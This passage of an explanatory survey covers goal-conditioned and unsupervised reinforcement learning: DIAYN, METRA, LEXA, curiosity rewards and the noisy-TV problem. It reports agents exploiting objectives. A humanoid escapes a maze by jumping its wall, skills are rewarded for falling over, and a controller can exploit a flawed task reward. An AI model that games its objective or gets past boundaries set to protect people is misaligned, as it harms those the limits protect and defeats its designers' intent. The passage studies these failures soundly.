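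The correction gives each example a weight of $Z$ and adds $\ln Z$ to the score of each action. The only extra information it needs is whether a run ended in failure. On 12 tasks that Li and colleagues deliberately made hazardous, the corrected agents spent at least about as much time at the goal as the uncorrected ones on every task, and clearly more on nine. The designer still has to define failure, which in these experiments meant falling or entering a danger zone, but not touching a maze wall.

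The correction restores the original objective, which allows a great deal of risk. If the goal state is a car's destination, crashing halfway scores the same as staying parked, because neither car can arrive. Under most of the driving rewards that Knox and colleagues scored, the crash came out ahead. But any trip with some chance of arriving scores higher than staying parked, so a car should set off even if it would crash on 999 trips out of 1,000. The intersection reward allowed far less risk, at one crash in six crossings.

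Side effects make it hard to decide how much a goal state should include. If a robot has to put a cup on a shelf and the goal lists only the cup's position, breaking a plate on the way doesn't count against it. A complete picture of the kitchen would include the plate, but also the position of every chair and the time on the clock, and the robot may work to restore things that nobody cares about. Choosing which parts of the state belong in the goal is much like choosing the terms of a reward. Even a complete picture omits harm that leaves no trace. *Counterfactual Rollouts for Offline Contrastive Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of an agent that must reach its goal without touching lava, where the agent's final position doesn't show which route it took.

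Some tasks, such as running as fast as possible, patrolling a building or driving considerately for a year, have no final state to reach. Zhang and colleagues write that their method can't directly take abstract goals, rules about the order of events or the objectives of a whole mission. Somebody must first translate them into states or checks that a program can observe. Adding history to the state can help, as it did in the road task with two stretches. A patrolling robot's state could record which rooms it has visited tonight, but somebody has to design that record.

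A correct goal also doesn't guarantee that the agent learns to pursue it everywhere, since the agent may rely on a cue that happened to accompany the goal in training, as the agent in CoinRun did.

People usually want several things at once, which again requires weights. Bastankhah and colleagues extended their simple model to several goals by averaging the goals' vectors, weighted by how desirable each goal is. With two goals weighted 0.5 each, the agent reached both about equally often. If one goal were delivering a parcel and the other keeping the battery charged, somebody would have to decide how many deliveries would justify letting the battery go flat.

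## Agents that set their own goals

A contrastive agent learns without a hand-written reward, but a person still has to choose its goal before training starts. In unsupervised reinforcement learning, the agent first practises in an environment without a goal, and a person chooses a task for it afterwards. If this worked perfectly, one long practice phase could replace reward design for many later tasks.

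The agent still needs an objective while it practises. Some methods have it try to return to situations it has seen before. Others have it learn a set of behaviours, called skills, that an observer could tell apart.

### Practising on remembered images

Warde-Farley, Van de Wiele and colleagues (2018), in *Unsupervised Control through Non-Parametric Discriminative Rewards*, built an agent called DISCERN that draws its goals from its own memory:

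1. The agent stores images of what it has seen and picks one at random as its goal.
2. It acts for a fixed number of steps.
3. A second network looks at the final image and guesses which stored image was the goal, choosing between the real one and several decoys.
4. Training makes the network's guesses more accurate.
5. The agent's reward, between 0 and 1, is how similar the network finds the final image to the goal.
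6. In some runs, the algorithm replaces the goal with an image from near the end of the run and sets the reward to 1, so a failed attempt still provides an example of success.

The agent therefore learns its own test of success. In the Atari game Seaquest, it learned to move its submarine to the position in the goal image and ignore the fish. The agent doesn't control the fish, so their final positions give no information about which goal it had. A reward based on matching pixels counts the fish too, and agents trained with it never learned to reach goals reliably.

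The same test also ignores things the agent could control but has not learned to. In a task with a pole balanced on a cart, the agent matched the cart's position but not the pole's angle, which is what a person would usually care about. In a three-dimensional maze, it learned to match the wall and horizon in the goal image but not the place where the image was taken.

DISCERN can practise only on states it has already reached. *Discovering and Achieving Goals via World Models* (Mendonca, Rybkin and colleagues, 2021) introduced LEXA, an agent designed to seek out new ones. LEXA learns a world model, a network that predicts the result of each action, and uses imagined runs in this model to train two policies, an explorer and an achiever. The explorer looks for states where several predictors give different forecasts of what comes next. It then goes there in the real environment, and the images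 it collects become practice goals for the achiever. After training, a person gives the achiever an image of the desired result.

The achiever needs a measure of how close it is to the goal, and Mendonca and colleagues tried two. One compares the world model's internal representations of the current image and the goal image. The other, temporal distance, estimates how many steps it would take to get from one to the other.

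| Test goals | Success with image similarity | Success with temporal distance |
|---|---|---|
| Moving objects in a kitchen | 6.0% | 37.5% |
| Moving blocks between bins | 45.8% | 69.4% |
| Poses of a four-legged robot | 56.1% | 31.4% |
| Poses of a two-legged walker | 73.1% | 36.7% |

None of the four earlier methods tested exceeded 0.23% in the kitchen, so LEXA was a large advance. But neither image similarity nor temporal distance worked best on every task. A robot arm takes up much of the image and is easy to move into place, so an agent that maximises image similarity matches the arm's position and neglects the kettle. Temporal distance gives the arm less weight because the arm can get back into position in a few steps. When the goal is a body pose, there is no separate object to move, and image similarity works better. The designer therefore has to know what kind of task people will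 later want, even though the agent trains without a task.

The agent in *Walk the Random Walk* (Mezghani, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2022) wanders at random and learns to estimate the distance between states by predicting whether two of them are a few steps apart. In a maze with four rooms, using this distance directly as the reward led the agent into a wall. Using the shortest path through a network of remembered states instead fixed this, and the agent then reached almost every goal. In a task where an arm pushes a puck, the direct distance worked slightly better than the shortest path. Nothing in the agent's training indicated that people cared about the puck and not the arm.

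### Skills that a second network can tell apart

The best-known method for learning skills comes from Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity is All You Need*, usually shortened to DIAYN. At the start of each run, the algorithm draws a skill number $z$ at random, and the policy receives this number as an input throughout the run. After each step, a network called the discriminator guesses the number from the state $s$ alone. The agent's reward is

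$$r = \ln q(z \mid s) - \ln p(z)$$

where $q(z \mid s)$ is the probability the discriminator gives to the correct number and $p(z)$ is the chance of drawing that number. The discriminator learns to guess better while the policy learns to visit states that make guessing easier.

Together they maximise the mutual information between states and skills, which is how much seeing the state reduces uncertainty about the skill:

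$$I(S;Z) = H(Z) - H(Z \mid S)$$

$H(Z)$ is the uncertainty about the skill before seeing the state, and $H(Z \mid S)$ is what remains afterwards.

An agent on a square board might have two skills, each drawn half the time. If both skills wander over the whole board, the discriminator can do no better than chance, so the reward and the mutual information are both 0. If one skill stays in the top half and the other in the bottom half, every state identifies the skill. The reward is then $\ln 1 - \ln 0.5$, or 0.69 per step, the maximum for two skills. A skill that strays into a cell where the discriminator assigns it a probability of 10% gets −1.61 for that step.

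But two skills that stay still in neighbouring cells also earn 0.69 per step, because mutual information depends on whether skills can be told apart, not on how much they differ. DIAYN therefore adds a bonus for acting randomly, which pushes each skill to spread out as far as it can while remaining distinguishable from the others.

With no reward for moving, a simulated one-legged hopper learned to hop forwards and backwards, balance and dive. Ordinary algorithms trained on the standard hopping reward score 1,000 to 3,000. Some of the hopper's skills scored at least 1,000 on that reward, but so did standing still for a whole run. A four-legged "ant" learned to walk in many kinds of curves but never in a straight line.

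The designers' choices probably helped the hopper stay upright. Its run ends when it falls, and the term $-\ln p(z)$ makes the reward positive whenever the discriminator does better than chance, so a longer run earns more. Without that term, the reward would never be positive, and the best policy would be to end the run as soon as possible. Eysenbach and colleagues suggest removing the term in environments where the agent should finish quickly, so a designer still has to decide whether to include it.

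### Distance instead of difference

Park, Rybkin and Levine (2023), in *METRA*, replaced mutual information with an objective that rewards distance. A network $\phi$ gives each state a position on a map with only a few dimensions, and each skill $z$ is a direction on that map. The reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ is

$$r = \big(\phi(s') - \phi(s)\big)\cdot z$$

Two states that are one step apart can be at most 1 apart on the map, so the network can't raise the reward by stretching it.

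Suppose the map is the agent's position in a corridor. The skill "right" earns 1 for each step to the right, the skill "left" earns 1 for each step to the left, and sitting still earns nothing. Over a run, the rewards add up to the net distance the agent has moved in the chosen direction. A METRA agent therefore gains nothing by going in circles, unlike Randløv and Alstrøm's bicycle agent.

Because the map is small, training uses it to represent the longest journeys. For a walking robot, these are usually changes in its position on the floor, not in the positions of its legs. Park and colleagues compared METRA with 11 earlier methods in five simulated environments. Only METRA learned to make a four-legged robot and a humanoid move around in different directions using camera images alone. Methods that sought out new states mostly produced chaotic movements, because a body with many joints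 can always move into a new pose.

The researchers used no rewards or demonstrations, but they coloured the floor so the agent could work out its location from the images. They also chose how many dimensions the map had, from two for the humanoid to four for the four-legged robot.

METRA's distance between two states is the same in both directions, so its map can place them no further apart than the number of steps in the shorter journey between them. Breaking a plate takes one step and mending it may be impossible, but the map has to place the whole plate and the broken one within one step of each other. Park and colleagues say this mattered little in their environments, where most moves were easy to reverse, and suggest using a distance that depends on direction in others.

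### How many tasks the skills cover

Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021) proved in *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* that methods which maximise mutual information, such as DIAYN, do not learn an optimal skill for every task, however many skills they learn.

A policy can be plotted as a point by how often it visits each state, a geometry that Karwowski and colleagues later applied to Goodhart's law. The possible points form a shape with corners, and a reward that depends only on the state always has a best policy at one of them. Maximising mutual information pushes skills as far as possible from their average, so they end up at corners too. Each skill is therefore the best policy for some reward, though possibly one that nobody would write, such as a reward for falling over.

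Except in special cases, the number of distinct skills is at most the number of states. All the skills must be equally far from the average, as points on a circle are equally far from its centre. Three points determine a circle, and a fourth lies on it only by coincidence. More states allow more such points, but still at most one per state. Any further skills duplicate earlier ones.

The number of corners can be far larger, up to $|A|^{|S|}$ with $|A|$ actions and $|S|$ states. A board of 16 cells with four moves allows at most 16 distinct skills but up to $4^{16}$, or about 4.3 billion, corners. The best available skill will therefore be a poor solution to many tasks, however many skills the designer asks for.

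Eysenbach and colleagues also proved that the skills provide the best starting point for an agent that must adapt to the worst possible reward and is penalised for changing how often it visits each state. That starting point is the average of how often the skills visit each state, which the agent can reproduce by picking a skill at random and running it. So the skills may be more useful as a place to start learning than as finished solutions.

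This second result assumes an idealised agent that can adjust its visit counts directly, without finding out which actions produce them. In DIAYN's experiments, starting from the best skill did speed up learning on all three simulated robots. The comparison did not count the earlier practice, which saves training overall only if enough later tasks share it.

### Curious agents and a television

Curiosity is a simpler objective than either of these. The agent predicts what will happen next, and its reward is the size of its error, so it goes where it still has something to learn. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018), Burda, Edwards and colleagues found that this reward alone could be enough for an agent to learn to play many Atari games. When curious agents controlled both sides in two-player Pong, they played long rallies, since their reward did not favour ending a rally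 by winning the point.

Burda and colleagues also tested a thought experiment called the noisy-TV problem by putting a television in a maze and giving the agent an action that changed the channel. If the television shows one of 100 pictures at random, even a perfect predictor gives the right one a probability of only 1%. Its error, measured as the negative natural logarithm of that probability, is 4.6 every time the agent changes the channel, whereas the error in a new corridor shrinks as the corridor becomes familiar. The television drastically slowed learning, although in long runs some agents eventually reached the maze's reward consistently. The researchers add that a poor model or a partly hidden environment can cause the same problem without real randomness.

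According to *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021), the problem appeared in 1991, soon after the first curiosity rewards, and the first remedy was to reward a decrease in prediction error instead of the error itself. Another remedy is to compare only features that help identify the agent's own actions, but this fails when the agent has a remote control for the TV. Counting visits to each state works in small grids but not where the agent rarely sees the same state twice.

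Standard measures of exploration can hide the failure. Bastankhah and colleagues put a source of noise in one room of a maze and compared a curious agent with a contrastive agent that had a single goal. The curious agent spent two to four times as long in the noisy room. It still scored higher on coverage, reaching 91% of the possible states compared with the contrastive agent's 36%, because each new burst of noise counted as a new state.

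Mohamed, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Representations for Exploration*, introduced C-TeC, a method that avoids this problem. It trains contrastive encoders and rewards the agent for visiting states that the encoders match poorly to their futures. Fresh noise at every step doesn't help the encoders identify the right future, so they learn to ignore it, and the noisy television did not affect the agent's performance. C-TeC also unlocked more achievements than other exploration methods in Craftax, a survival game, without any reward from the game.

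In a U-shaped maze, C-TeC's humanoid learned to escape by jumping over the wall. Mohamed and colleagues call this behaviour unexpected, and none of the other methods they tried produced it. The behaviour is a success for exploration, but it would have been dangerous if the wall had been there to keep a robot away from people. The objective has no term that distinguishes the two cases.

### Putting human preferences back in

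Skill discovery has the same problem. DIAYN rewards skills that are easy to tell apart, as falling over is from walking, so its running robot learned to do flips and to flop on its nose. *COLLIE* (2026) points out that distance-based methods such as METRA also ignore what people want, which wastes practice when there are many possible states. In a simulator, practising a useless skill wastes only computing time, but a real robot could damage itself or hurt someone.

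The simplest correction is for researchers to decide beforehand which differences matter and limit the discriminator's input to those. When Eysenbach and colleagues gave it only the ant's centre of mass, the ant could no longer earn reward with a distinctive leg position and had to go to different places. This improved its results on a later task of walking to five points in order. Mohamed and colleagues restricted their method to the position of the robot's torso, or of a cube that a robot arm had to move, and it again covered more states than the other methods.

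Other researchers use human input more directly. Among the methods *COLLIE* surveys, one adds safety constraints while the agent learns its skills, another identifies regions people prefer, and a third encourages skills to agree with human values. *Leveraging Human Feedback for Semantically-Relevant Skill Discovery* (2026) continues this work. *Diverse Skill Discovery for Quadruped Robots via Unsupervised Learning* (2026) describes an earlier method for four-legged robots that reached a wide range of states using prior knowledge from the user. These methods depend more on the designer, but they produce skills that people are more likely to use.

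In some recent work, the task again influences which skills an agent learns. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026) contrasts its agent, Wayfarer, with METRA and a related method, which finish learning their skills before a controller learns to combine them. Wayfarer trains its skills and controller together, so its attempts at the task affect which skills it discovers. This should reduce useless skills, but it also lets a flawed task reward affect the skills.

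### Predicting practice and predicting use

A designer can predict the general character of the behaviour during practice, but not much detail. On the square board, DIAYN's two skills should divide the cells between them, but a left-right split scores exactly as well as a top-bottom one. Eysenbach and colleagues found that changing the random seed had little effect on the overall range of skills, so the variety is fairly predictable even though nobody can predict what a particular skill will do. A designer can predict more from METRA's objective, which should produce long journeys in many directions. Nobody could have predicted from either objective whether the robot would learn to fall on its face.

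An agent's behavior is easier to predict once practice is over, because the policy no longer changes. A person can run each skill, watch it and keep the good ones. For a DIAYN agent with 50 skills, that means watching 50 short videos. But this takes a person's time, and a skill that looks safe in the practice environment may not be safe elsewhere.

The person also has to tell the agent what they want, but a skill's number doesn't show what the skill does. In *Learn Goal-Conditioned Policy with Intrinsic Motivation for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2021) note that such skills normally need an outside reward before they can be used for a new task. They train a second policy that receives an image or text description of what a skill achieved and learns to reproduce that result. METRA can instead choose the skill that points from the present state towards the goal on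 its map. In Park and colleagues' tests, it did better than three other methods on all five goal-reaching tasks.

DIAYN can also be used to imitate an expert. Given a recording of the expert, its discriminator picks the skill most likely to have produced the recording and scores the match. Across 600 recordings from simple control tasks, skills with higher scores tended to imitate the expert more closely, so a user could reject a low-scoring skill before running it. The recordings came from other training runs of the same algorithm, which probably made them easier to match than human demonstrations. On the running robot, DIAYN could imitate standing upright, flipping and falling on its face, but not a handstand.

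A goal image is easier to supply than a reward, but it can be ambiguous. When a person gives LEXA a picture of a moved kettle, the picture doesn't show whether the arm's position also matters. That depends on the distance measure, which was chosen before training.

Tasks that need several skills in a row usually require a controller that learns from a task reward which skill to use next. When the ant had to visit five points, the controller chose a new skill every 100 steps and received a reward of 1 for each point reached in the right order. The designer did not have to write a reward for walking but still had to write one for where to walk. If that reward contains a mistake, the controller can use the ready-made skills to exploit it.
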